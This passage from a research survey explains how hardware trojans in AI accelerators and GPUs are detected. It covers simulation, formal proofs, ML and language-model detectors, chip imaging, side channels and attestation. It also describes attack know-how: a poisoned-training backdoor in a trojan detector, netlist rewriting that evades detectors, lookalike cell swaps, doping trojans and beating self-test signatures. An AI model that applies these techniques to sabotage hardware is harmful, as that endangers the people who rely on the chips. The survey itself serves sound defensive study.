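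Tang's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips* (2025) reports Nvidia's reply that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Reber's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published on the company's blog, repeated the denial and opposed building any kill switches into GPUs. Neither the summons nor the denials came with technical evidence. The regulator asked Nvidia to submit supporting documents, and Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons typically isn't a penalty under Chinese law. To prove its denial, Nvidia would have to let inspectors examine the H20's design and firmware, and then show that the chips in Chinese data centres match them.

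## Can a trojan be found in a chip's design before it is made?

An inspector who has a chip's design can look for a trojan before the foundry makes the first chip. Engineers write the design as register-transfer-level code, or RTL, which describes how data moves between the chip's storage elements on each clock cycle. Design software then turns the RTL into a netlist. If the carmaker is building its own accelerator and has licensed one block from another company, it can search both the RTL and the netlist for anything hidden in that block, though neither would show a change the foundry makes later.

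### Waiting for a rare trigger

Engineers mostly test a design by simulating it. They feed inputs to a software model of the circuit and compare its outputs with the ones they expect, so a trojan shows up only if its trigger occurs during the simulation. Suppose the trigger needs four internal signals to take particular values at the same moment, and each signal takes its value once in 100 cycles. If the signals are independent, the chance of a match in any one cycle is

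$$p=\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^4=10^{-8}$$

and random inputs need $1/p$, or 100 million cycles, on average to activate the trojan. A trigger that waits for one particular 32-bit value needs $2^{32}$ cycles, or about 4.3 billion. At 1,000 simulated cycles a second, 100 million cycles take 28 hours and 4.3 billion take 50 days.

Signals in a real circuit are seldom independent, because they share inputs. Four rare values may tend to occur together, which makes the trigger easier to activate. They may also never coincide, so an attacker has to check that the trigger can occur.

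Testers can do much better than random inputs by targeting signals that rarely take one of their values. They run a short simulation to identify these signals, then use a solver to work backwards through the gates to inputs that produce the rare values. If such inputs gave each of the four signals its rare value half the time, the average wait would fall from 100 million cycles to 16.

But the testers don't know which four signals the attacker chose. With 1,000 rare signals, there are about 41 billion groups of four. One input that gives 50 rare signals their rare values at once covers 230,300 of those groups, so some methods search for large sets of signals that can take their rare values together. Even then, covering every group would take at least about 180,000 such inputs. *ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) notes that substantial overheads have been reported for these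 methods on large designs.

In COVERT, Hasan and colleagues adapt the idea for buyers who don't have the processor's design. They identify rare events in open-source processors and have a language model write programs that cause them. This relies on the unknown processor being similar enough for the same programs to cause rare events in it too.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2024) points out that testing never produces a false positive. A wrong output means the design is wrong, although the cause may be an ordinary bug. But testing misses a trojan that leaves the outputs correct even when triggered, such as one that leaks a key through the chip's power use.

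### Proving what a design can't do

Formal verification uses a proof instead of trial inputs. An engineer states a property, such as "the status light never depends on the encryption key", and a tool searches for any sequence of inputs that breaks it. If it proves that none exists, the result covers every input, so a trigger that occurs once in 4.3 billion cycles is no more likely to escape detection than a common one.

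A full proof is difficult for large designs because a block with $n$ bits of storage can be in up to $2^n$ states, and the proof has to account for every state the block can reach. Engineers therefore often use bounded model checking, which covers every input but only for a limited number of cycles. If the check starts from a reset and covers 100 cycles, it will miss a trojan that counts 1,000 cycles before activating.

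A proof also covers only the properties that were specified. According to Popryho and colleagues, formal verification can replace a golden reference only if the specification captures all allowed behaviour, which is feasible for restricted classes of design. Some trojans would satisfy even a complete specification of the outputs. Heidary and Joardar, for example, rewired adders so that they wear out early. The adders still add correctly, so a proof that the circuit's logic is correct would still succeed.

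*A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (2023) avoids the need for a golden reference by comparing two copies of the same design. It applies to accelerators in which earlier jobs don't affect the result of the current one. Both copies receive the same input $x$, but their internal states $s$ and $s'$ may differ, and the tool tries to prove that

$$\text{out}(s,x)=\text{out}(s',x)\quad\text{for all } s,\,s',\,x$$

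If a trojan counts jobs, its counter can hold different values in the two copies, so the proof fails if the count can change an output, however high the trojan counts. The image classifiers that Ahmed and colleagues built with their altered FINN compiler should treat every image independently, so this method might have caught their trojan. It would miss a trojan that responds to a pattern in the current image, because both copies would give the same wrong answer. The method also doesn't yet cover processors, whose results normally depend on earlier instructions.

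Information-flow tracking checks where data can go. The tool gives each signal a mark $t$, which is 1 if secret data could affect the signal and 0 otherwise, and passes the marks through every gate. For an AND gate with inputs $a$ and $b$,

$$t_{\text{out}}=(t_a\wedge b)\vee(t_b\wedge a)\vee(t_a\wedge t_b)$$

If $a$ is secret and $b$ is an ordinary 0, the output is 0 whatever $a$ is, so it is not marked. If $b$ is 1, the output reveals $a$, so it is marked. In a simulation, this method finds only leaks that occur during the test, but a formal tool can check the marks for all inputs.

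The same technique can protect critical data from interference. The carmaker could require that the weights come only from the chip's external memory. The trojan by Warnecke and colleagues would break that rule because it replaces 30 weights with values from its own table. But the accelerator's output has to depend on the image, so a trojan that makes it misread a stop sign with a sticker on it could escape detection by using only permitted routes. Tracking also misses leaks through power use unless somebody models the power separately, because it follows only wires and stored values.

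### Gates that look out of place

Without a list of properties, an inspector can look for gates that are unusually hard to control or observe. Controllability estimates how much work it takes to force a signal to a given value. Each of the chip's inputs costs 1, and for an AND gate

$$C_1(\text{out})=C_1(a)+C_1(b)+1,\qquad C_0(\text{out})=\min\big(C_0(a),C_0(b)\big)+1$$

where $C_1$ is the cost of forcing a 1 and $C_0$ the cost of forcing a 0. A single AND gate connected to the chip's inputs has a $C_1$ of 3. A balanced tree of 31 AND gates that checks whether 32 inputs are all 1 has a $C_1$ of 63 but a $C_0$ of only 6, and this imbalance stands out. Observability estimates how hard it is to make a change in the signal visible at an output.

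Scoring how hard each signal is to control or observe needs only the netlist and is fast. However, Popryho and colleagues report many false positives from COTD, a method based on these scores. Some legitimate circuits are also hard to control, including those that switch off idle parts of the chip and those used to test it after manufacture. An attacker can also design a trojan to have ordinary scores. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites ATTRITION, a learning program that builds trojans to evade detectors that examine only the design.

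ADVERSARIAL, the detector by Popryho and colleagues, learns what is normal from the suspect design itself. It rewrites the netlist using only two-input AND gates and inverters, then describes each connection by its source $u$, its destination $v$ and one of four types $r$. The type records which of the two inputs the connection enters and whether it inverts the signal. The detector learns a list of numbers $\mathbf v$ for each gate and a matrix $\mathbf R$ for each type, so that the score

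$$s(u,r,v)=\mathbf{v}_u^{\top}\mathbf{R}_r\mathbf{v}_v$$

is higher for real connections than for invented ones. Arithmetic circuits repeat the same patterns many times, so the detector predicts their connections well. Gates whose connections fit badly move up a list for an engineer to inspect.

Popryho and colleagues tried this on designs with up to 9.87 million nodes (gates and terminals). In the largest design, 171 nodes belonged to trojans that the researchers had inserted, and the top 10% of the list contained 154 of them. But that 10% was 987,000 nodes, and only about one in 6,400 was part of a trojan. An engineer needs to recognise only one of a trojan's gates to start tracing the rest, but 987,000 nodes are still far too many to read, so the list is more useful for choosing where to apply slower checks.

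The results on smaller circuits varied widely. The top 10% of the list contained every trojan gate in one circuit from Trust-Hub, a public collection of designs with inserted trojans, but only 10% of them in another, the same as picking gates at random. Popryho and colleagues think large designs are easier because they contain more repetition. The Trust-Hub circuits also lacked the built-in test circuitry that an engineer would have to filter out of a commercial design.

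### Classifiers and the circuits they have seen

Other detectors learn from netlists with labelled trojan gates. An early one by Hasegawa and colleagues used five structural features, such as the distance to the nearest flip-flop (a circuit that stores one bit). It found 82.6% of trojan gates in Trust-Hub circuits. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) calculates from the published results that the detector also flagged about half of the clean gates, so about 95% of its flags were false alarms.

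Later classifiers score much better, but Xiao and colleagues found that these scores depend heavily on how researchers divide the benchmark into training and test sets. Trust-Hub contains several versions of the same host circuit with different trojans. If researchers pool all the gates and set some aside at random for testing, the training set will contain gates almost identical to the test gates. In the four host families with more than one version, 46,626 of 46,628 clean gates shared a name with a gate in another version.

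Xiao and colleagues trained the same classifiers on 16 netlists from five host families and changed only the division between training and test gates. They used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged gates that belong to a trojan) with recall $R$ (the share of trojan gates found):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table shows averages over the five families for two standard types of classifier, both built from many decision trees.

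| Test gates come from | F1, random forest | F1, XGBoost | Trojan gates found by XGBoost | Clean gates flagged by XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same pool as the training gates | 0.914 | 0.946 | 93.7% | 0.11% |
| A netlist left out of training | 0.636 | 0.732 | 72.8% | 0.24% |
| A host circuit left out of training | 0.460 | 0.464 | 54.9% | 0.74% |

The bottom row is closest to the carmaker's situation if the licensed block is new to the classifier. In a netlist with a million gates, a false-positive rate of 0.74% gives about 7,400 false alarms. With the host circuit left out, the classifiers found at least 92% of trojan gates in one family but at most 20% in another. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that five families are too few to predict the result for an industrial design.

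A graph neural network learns its own features from the way the gates connect. Each gate starts with a list of numbers that describes it, and in each round the network combines this list with those of the gate's neighbours. After three rounds, a gate's list reflects everything up to three connections away. The network can classify single gates this way, or combine the lists to classify a whole design. GNN4TJ classifies whole designs, using a graph of how data flows through the RTL. It needs designs labelled as clean or infected. Such a network may also have difficulty relating a trigger to a payload many connections away.

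Rewriting a circuit without changing its function can fool these networks. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) describes NetDeTox, a tool that rearranges netlists to hide stolen designs from graph networks that look for piracy. It evaded them in 90% of cases. Detecting piracy is a different task from detecting trojans, but a saboteur could try the same approach to hide a trojan.

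The detector can also contain a backdoor. *PoisonedGNN* (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2023) considers a company that pays someone else to train its trojan detector and checks the result on clean test designs, much as the carmaker checked its sign classifier. The dishonest trainer adds a small extra circuit to some of the training designs and labels them "clean". The detector then works normally on other designs but passes those with the extra circuit, even if they contain a trojan. In tests on GNN4TJ with three kinds of Trust-Hub circuit, up to 100% of the trojan designs with the extra circuit passed as clean.

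The extra circuit must not change what the chip does, and its signals must switch often enough to look normal in simulation. The attacker also needs access to both the detector's training and the chip's design. The attacker could be one supplier that sells both the detector and the chip design, or two people who agree on the mark.

### Language models that read the code

RTL contains names and comments that a netlist graph leaves out, and language models can use them. PEARL, from the University of Missouri, prompts a general-purpose model to say whether a piece of RTL contains a trojan, with no examples, one example or several. TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate* reports accuracy of up to 97% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 91% with DeepSeek-V2, on Trust-Hub and two older sets of circuits. PEARL needs no golden reference and explains its answers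 in writing.

TechRadar treats the remaining 3% as undetected trojans, but that error rate can also include false alarms. If PEARL wrongly flagged 3% of clean designs, a company that scanned 1,000 of them would get 30 false alarms. That is manageable if the explanations help an engineer dismiss them quickly.

A language model may also detect a trojan because its training data included a description of it. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) reports that nearly all of VerilogEval, a standard test of writing hardware code, had leaked into the training data of most commercial models examined. The trojans in Trust-Hub, a different benchmark, could also be in that data, since *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* (Shakya, He and colleagues, 2017) described them years before these models existed. A high score on Trust-Hub may therefore partly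 reflect memorisation.

One way to check whether a model has memorized the benchmarks is to alter the code and test again. *TrojanWhisper* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) did this with designs for a memory, an encryption circuit and a serial port. Gemini 1.5 Pro still found every trojan without a false alarm. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each found 85.7% of the trojans, but only 66.7% of Llama 3.1's alarms were correct. All three models became worse at locating the lines that contained the trigger and payload. Newer models may be better at finding trojans, but the benchmarks have also had more time to enter their training data.

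Another approach uses the language model only to turn code into lists of numbers, which a small model then classifies. *TrojanLoC* (2025) trains such classifiers on more than 17,000 designs to detect a trojan, name its type and find the lines it occupies. This much larger collection should reduce dependence on a few familiar circuits, if its designs and trojans really differ from one another.

VeriChat (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) is an assistant for engineers that looks up research papers and can run simulation and formal tools on a design. Its only trojan test used a block from an encryption circuit. After receiving the bytes DE, AD and BE in a row, the block sends its secret key out through a status light, one bit per clock cycle. Random bytes would trigger this about once in 16.8 million tries.

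VeriChat found seven bits of storage that the block didn't need. It wrote a test containing the exact three-byte trigger, and the key leaked in simulation. After VeriChat's third attempt to phrase the property, a formal tool also found a case in which the light came on when it should have stayed off. The tool reported this at step 1, too early for a three-byte trigger, so it probably started from a state in which the trojan was already armed. The simulation is better evidence of the leak.

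This approach is useful because the language model only has to suggest where to look, and the other tools test the suggestion. But this case was easy because the code contained signals named `trojan_armed` and `leak_bit_cnt`, names a saboteur would avoid. Saha and colleagues also report a score of 87.73%, which is the share of correct factual claims in VeriChat's answers to 40 questions about hardware security, not a detection rate.

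### From benchmarks to real accelerators

*Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB* (Krieg, 2023) calls Trust-Hub the de facto standard for testing methods like these. Its circuits are small by modern standards. The 16 netlists that Xiao and colleagues used contain 49,124 gates in total, and the seven serial-port circuits average 215 each. The trojans are fixed and public, so they don't adapt to new detectors as an attacker would.

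Benchmark users often know beforehand that a circuit contains a trojan. In *The Seeker's Dilemma*, Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark in which the inspector doesn't know whether a circuit is infected, just as the carmaker wouldn't know whether a licensed block is. *An Automated Pre-Silicon IP Trustworthiness Assessment for Hardware Assurance* describes a tool that its developers tested on 90 designs, some with trojans and some without, ranging from 100 to 100,000 flip-flops. The tool raised very few false alarms but missed some trojans, and its developers say it can't prove that a design is free of them.

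Less work has been published on AI accelerators. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used an automated system based on language models to examine one module of NVDLA, an accelerator whose design NVIDIA has made public. The system identified what needed protecting, proposed threats, wrote tests and ran them in simulation. The module receives configuration requests and passes them to the accelerator's other units, and the system tested whether the module checks that the sender has permission.

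The system sent 31 requests. It flagged the 30 that reached the other units as security violations, and the remaining one went to an unused address. All 30 flags concern the same design choice. The request format has no field for the sender's permissions, so the module can't check them. According to the survey, whether this is a weakness depends on what the rest of the chip allows to reach the module. The study wasn't a search for trojans, and it didn't cover the arithmetic circuits or the accelerator as a whole.

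In *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, Islam, Tabassum and colleagues found that security research had concentrated on popular accelerators, especially GPUs, and paid little attention to TPUs or chips built specifically for language models. They also found no standard platform for testing the security of accelerator designs. They report that the methods for testing a chip before manufacture scale poorly and generally can't check for combinations of attacks.

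## Can a finished chip be shown to match its design?

Suppose the carmaker has checked the design of its accelerator and sent the layout to a foundry. Someone could still alter the layout on the way or at the foundry. When the chips come back, the carmaker can measure them or look inside them for differences from the design. Neither method finds a trojan that was already in the design, because the chip would match the design.

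### Comparing a chip with a golden one

Most trojans draw some power even while dormant, because the trigger circuit has to process the signals it monitors. They also add load to the wires they tap, which slows those signals slightly. An inspector may therefore be able to detect a trojan without triggering it, by running the same program on a suspect chip and a golden one and comparing their power use, signal delays or electromagnetic emissions.

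The trouble is that clean chips differ too, because no factory makes two exactly alike. If an inspector measures the power use of chip $c$ many times, measurement $r$ gives

$$P_{c,r}=\mu+\tau+d_c+e_{c,r}$$

where $\mu$ is the average for a clean chip, $\tau$ is what the trojan adds, $d_c$ is this chip's own deviation from the average, and $e_{c,r}$ is measurement noise. If the deviations have a standard deviation of $\sigma_d$ and the noise one of $\sigma_e$, the average of $N$ measurements has a typical error of

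$$\sqrt{\sigma_d^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{N}}$$

Suppose clean chips draw 100 watts, give or take 2, the measurement noise is 1 watt, and the trojan adds 0.01 watts. Averaging a million measurements of a chip reduces the noise to 0.001 watts, but it doesn't reduce the 2-watt variation between chips, because $d_c$ is the same in every measurement. The trojan's contribution is still 200 times smaller than an ordinary difference between clean chips.

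As a rule of thumb, side-channel analysis can typically detect trojans as small as a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design's size, according to Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues (2015) in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*. NVIDIA's H100, a GPU for data centres, has 80 billion transistors, so a trojan smaller than roughly 8 to 80 million transistors could escape detection. A circuit that is triggered by one particular 64-bit value needs only about a thousand transistors.

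The rule is crude, because the signal depends on how often the trojan's transistors switch as well as how many there are, but it shows why results from small chips don't carry over to GPUs. The trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built to replace 30 weights enlarged its circuit by 0.24%, which is above the limit. The same trojan would be a far smaller share of an H100.

The carmaker also needs to obtain a golden chip. Taking a chip apart to check it destroys the chip, so inspectors can measure it first and keep the measurements as the reference.

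Some methods don't need a reference. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* turns each recording of a chip's electromagnetic emissions into an image showing which frequencies occur at which times. A neural network extracts features from the images, and a statistical model uses them to estimate whether the recordings form one group or several. A second group may come from a trojan that was active in some recordings. Like other searches for outliers, this method fails if the trojan behaved the same way in every recording.

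### Measuring a small region at a time

A power meter measures the whole chip at once. An H100's die covers 814 square millimetres, so a sensor that picks up only one square millimetre would measure about 98 million transistors. If the rule of thumb also holds for small regions, the smallest detectable trojan would shrink to between 9,800 and 98,000 transistors. In practice, signals from neighbouring regions would make detection harder.

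In *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning on Quantum Diamond Microscope* (2022), Ashok, Turner and colleagues placed a thin diamond on an opened FPGA. Defects in the diamond glow with a brightness that depends on the magnetic field, so a camera can map the currents in the chip's power wires. Each pixel covered about 6 micrometres, compared with about 60 for a conventional electromagnetic probe. A neural network compressed the images, and a clustering program sorted them without labels showing which circuits were clean. The method detected trojans whose trigger circuit made up at least 0.5% of the logic.

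That share is larger than the rule of thumb's limit, but Ashok and colleagues didn't use a golden chip. Their microscope covers an area 3.7 millimetres across and takes one to five minutes per image, so imaging an H100 would require about 60 images and up to five hours. However, such GPUs sit upside down in their packages, so the thickness of the silicon would separate the diamond from the wiring and blur the image.

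Designers can also build sensors into the chip, such as small oscillators whose frequency changes if someone adds circuitry nearby. But Dubrova and colleagues point out that a dishonest manufacturer can alter the sensors too. Accelerators that combine several dies in one package can avoid this problem if the die with the sensor comes from a factory the buyer trusts. *ChipletQuake* (2025) tested the idea on a large FPGA, using one section to sense the electrical impedance of the section beside it. With 500 measurements per circuit, it could distinguish a clean encryption circuit from one with a trojan that leaked the key through its power use.

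ChipletQuake still needed measurements of the clean circuit for comparison. Experiments on FPGAs also avoid much of the difficulty with real chips. Researchers can load the clean and infected circuits onto the same piece of silicon, so the chip's own deviation, $d_c$, cancels out.

Because an accelerator contains many copies of the same arithmetic unit, an inspector could compare the copies on a single chip. That might expose a trojan in one unit, but not a trojan present in every unit.

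### Forty changes in four chips

Imaging can find much smaller changes. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared four real chips with their layouts. The chips came from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre manufacturing generations, where smaller numbers mean smaller transistors. Each chip consists mostly of standard cells, which are ready-made blocks that perform simple logic functions, with filler cells in the gaps.

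In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, a "red team" changed the design files because the researchers couldn't add trojans to finished chips. The team made ten changes per chip. In four places, the altered file showed filler where the chip had a working cell, as if the factory had added the cell. In the other six, the file showed a different cell from the one on the chip, as if the factory had swapped one for the other.

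A "blue team" that didn't know where the changes were then examined the chips. It milled away the package, etched off the silicon from the back with choline hydroxide, and photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software stitched thousands of images together, corrected the distortion and cut out each cell. To find added cells, the software looked for vias, the vertical metal connections between layers, in places where the design file showed filler. To find swapped cells, it compared each cell with another of the same name on the same chip.

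| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Swapped cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were swapped cells on the 28 nm chip. It also flagged 517 unchanged cells out of 3.4 million, or about one in 6,600, which is few enough for a person to check by eye. Debris or dust affected 161 cells, and on the 28 nm chip a hair could hide a whole row, so working in a clean room would help.

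The comparison covered only the standard cells. The published design files, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, contain just the cells' outlines and anonymised names, and omit the wiring and everything outside the standard-cell area.

### Cells with opposite functions that look the same

The misses at 28 nm could have been due to poor images or to the cells themselves. Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images to find out. For each type of cell, they aligned 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed random noise. They then compared every two types that had the same width but different functions:

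$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\text{vias that match}}{\text{all vias in the two cells, counting matches once}}$$

For instance, two cells with 12 matching vias out of 16 score 0.75. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older chips and 0.5 for the 28 nm chip.

They also used via positions to search for the red team's swaps and found all 24, including the three that the original method had missed. False alarms for swapped cells fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nm and from 343 to 91 at 28 nm. But at 65 nm they rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because the software misclassified bright spots in the images as vias.

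The red team chose its swaps at random, so the perfect detection rate may not hold against an attacker who chooses cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells with a similarity of 1 at 28 nm, and one such pair each at 90 and 40 nm. In nearly all the most similar pairs, the two cells had opposite functions, such as an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when they are the same. When two cells have identical via patterns, the method can't distinguish them.

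To show what an attacker could do with this, Dorschel and colleagues altered the layout of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges, so any program could read secret keys. They didn't manufacture the chip, but the existing images showed what nearly all of its cells would look like. This trojan has no trigger, so a test that tried to read protected memory would expose it. Adding a trigger would take considerably more swaps.

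A better microscope alone wouldn't solve the problem, since the vias are in the same places. Dorschel and colleagues instead recommend that designers avoid the lookalikes. For the 28 nm library, they told the design software not to use nine types of cell, which increased the chip's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. The attacker can still insert one of the nine, but it will no longer resemble the cell it replaces.

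Designers can also try to leave no room in the layout for an attacker to add cells, but this is hard to do completely. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025), four teams totaling 23 designers hardened layouts for a 7 nm process against a red team of three experts. Even the best layouts still had some weaknesses the red team could exploit.

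Avoiding lookalike cells works only against the attacker that Dorschel and colleagues assume, who swaps one library cell for another. A malicious foundry can do much more, such as changing the doping, the traces of other elements that determine how a transistor behaves. Dubrova and colleagues describe a doping trojan in a random number generator. It fixes 224 of the 256 stored bits from which the generator produces its numbers, so an attacker has to try about four billion possibilities instead of 2^128. The trojan changes only about 900 transistors, and the wiring looks normal. Some microscope techniques can reveal doping, but using them across a whole chip would be expensive.

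### What it would cost to image a GPU

The 28 nm chip took 36 hours for 0.962 square millimetres. At that rate, one microscope would need

$$\frac{814}{0.962}\times 36\ \text{hours}\approx 30{,}500\ \text{hours}$$

to image an H100, or about three and a half years. With 40 microscopes it would take about a month.

This figure is rough, since the imaging rates for the other three chips would give between 1.2 and 4.7 years. An H100 also has much smaller features than a 28 nm chip, and halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels. To photograph the wiring as well, the inspectors would have to expose more layers, one at a time. On the other hand, Puschner and colleagues didn't use a microscope designed for chips. Such microscopes exist, but Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, told the trade fair COMPAMED that a better one would cost several million dollars.

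Checking false alarms would also take time. An 814-square-millimetre die filled as densely as the 28 nm chip would have about 1.2 billion cells. At the improved method's rate of 91 false alarms per 1.47 million cells, an inspector would have about 77,000 to check, which would take about 1,300 hours at one minute each. Becker thought the procedure was worthwhile, even for ordinary chips, only if someone already had a specific suspicion.

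### From destroyed samples to working chips

The carmaker will not use the chips it images. How strongly a clean sample suggests that the other chips are clean depends on how the attacker inserted the trojan. A factory prints all the chips in a batch from the same masks, so a trojan in the masks is in every chip, and one thorough inspection could find it. Becker was describing this case when he said that a few random samples could rule out a trojan with high probability.

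But Ashok and colleagues point out that a foundry could make a second set of masks and put the trojan in only some of the chips. This would be expensive, but might be worth it for an attack on a bank or an army. If a share $p$ of a large batch has the trojan and inspectors destroy $k$ random chips, they miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^k$$

even if they recognise the trojan whenever they see it. After ten clean samples, up to 26% of the batch could still be infected, at 95% confidence. To have a 95% chance of finding a trojan that is in 5% of the chips, they would have to destroy 59. For H100s, that comes to about 200 years of microscope time. The carmaker should also choose the samples itself, since a dishonest supplier would send clean ones.

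Side-channel measurements can help check the remaining chips. If the carmaker measures the samples before destroying them, it can compare the rest of the batch against the results. Chips made from a second set of masks may then stand out as a group, but only if the trojan is large enough to show up in the measurements.

### Infrared light and self-tests

Some imaging methods leave the chip working. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, which ordinary camera sensors can still barely detect. For *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) removed the infrared filter from a digital camera and shone 1,070 nm light through the backs of chips already mounted on circuit boards. The light reflected off the lowest metal layers. The method works only if the package leaves the back of the silicon exposed, as many flip-chip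 packages do.

In Huang's images, each pixel covered 1.1 to 1.9 micrometres. Memory blocks and other large structures were clearly visible, but a logic gate on a 28 nm chip is about 0.8 micrometres tall, which is smaller than a pixel. On an H100, a pixel 1.1 micrometres wide would cover more than 100 transistors on average. Infrared imaging could therefore reveal a large added block but not a pair of swapped cells.

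Huang proposes combining it with self-tests. Many chips can feed themselves a series of test patterns and condense the results into a short signature, which they compare with the correct one. With a 32-bit signature, a faulty circuit passes by chance about once in 4.3 billion times. That is enough for accidental faults, but an attacker who knows the patterns can try variants of a trojan in simulation until one gives the correct signature. This takes about two billion attempts on average. The trojan in the random number generator passes the generator's self-test this way. Dubrova and colleagues suggest choosing the patterns with a key that the owner programs into the chip after manufacture, so that the attacker can't prepare for them.

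An attacker could still add a circuit that recognises the test and supplies the right answers. Huang proposes making the self-test depend on so much stored data that any such circuit would be large enough to show up in infrared. He estimates that a few bits would be enough at 28 nm, and that smaller processes would need more. This is a rough calculation rather than an experiment, and the extra circuitry would be visible only if it were all in one place. With this method, the carmaker could inspect the chip it will use without sending it to a laboratory and wondering whether the same chip came back.

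### X-rays

X-rays can show much finer detail. In ptychography, a beam scans a sample in overlapping steps, and a computer reconstructs an image from how the X-rays scatter. EPFL's *X-ray world record* reports that in 2024 researchers at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute imaged a chip in three dimensions at a resolution of 4 nanometres. The chip was from the 7 nm generation, according to *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*.

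However, the sample was less than 5 micrometres across, and the researchers had to cut it out of the chip. Data collection took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). At that rate, imaging an H100 would take about 190,000 years. Upgrading the X-ray source could in theory cut the 40 hours to one, but imaging an H100 would still take more than 4,000 years.

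A related technique, laminography, scans a flat chip at an angle without cutting out a sample. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* describes mounting a whole 16 nm chip, scanning an area of 300 by 300 micrometres at low resolution and then zooming in on a smaller part. The scans resolved details as small as about 19 nanometres across.

| Method | Detail | Effect on the chip |
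|---|---|---|
| Diamond microscope | About 6 micrometres per pixel | Package opened, chip still runs |
| Infrared | 1.1 to 1.9 micrometres per pixel | None |
| Electron microscope | Individual cells and vias | Destroyed |
| X-ray ptychography | 4 nanometres | Sample cut out |
| X-ray laminography | About 19 nanometres | No sample cut out |

Both X-ray methods need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building, and few exist. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022) describes a laboratory alternative that produces X-rays by aiming an electron microscope's beam at a thin target layer. Preparing the chip stops it from working, but inspectors can repeat the measurement.

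Time at a synchrotron is scarce, and researchers spend much of it looking for the right spot. MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026) describes a trial at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States in which an AI agent used live images to steer the X-ray beam and found the boundary between two regions of a chip. Such an agent could save the carmaker time if a side-channel measurement had already pointed to a suspicious region. Otherwise, the carmaker would have to scan the whole chip.

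## How is an accelerator verified on its way to the data centre?

The carmaker also needs accelerators for the data centre where it trains new versions of its classifier. Suppose it orders a server with eight H100s. The GPUs go through a packaging plant, a server builder, a distributor and several warehouses before they arrive, and anyone along the way could swap a part or alter its firmware. Imaging the GPUs in detail would destroy them, so the carmaker relies on attestation, in which each device signs a statement of its identity and its current firmware and settings.

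### From a fused key to a signed report

Verification begins at manufacture, when the maker gives each GPU its own private key, typically by burning a secret into fuses on the chip. The key should never leave the chip. The maker then issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine GPU.

When the GPU starts, it first runs a short program that nobody can change after manufacture. This program checks the maker's signature on the first stage of the firmware, records the stage's hash, and only then runs it. That stage does the same for the next one, and so on. Engineers call the recorded hashes measurements. They call the fixed program and the key a root of trust, because every later step depends on them. Many devices combine the measurements into a single value:

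$$R_i=\text{hash}(R_{i-1}\,\|\,m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the measurement of stage $i$, and $\|$ means writing one value after the other. Altering stage 2 changes $R_2$ and every later value of $R$. To hide the change, an attacker would have to find a later measurement that brings $R$ back to its expected value, which a good hash function makes infeasible. Altered firmware can record false measurements of the stages after it, but it can't remove its own measurement, because the previous stage recorded it before running the firmware.

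To get a report, the carmaker sends the GPU a new random number. The GPU returns its measurements, its settings and the random number, all signed with its key.

| The carmaker checks | A failure could mean |
|---|---|
| The maker's certificate for the GPU's key | A counterfeit, or a key that the maker has revoked |
| The signature on the report | Someone forged or altered the report |
| The random number | Someone sent an old report |
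| The measurements, against the maker's reference values | Altered or outdated firmware, or an update missing from the reference list |
| The settings | A debugging mode that exposes the GPU's memory |

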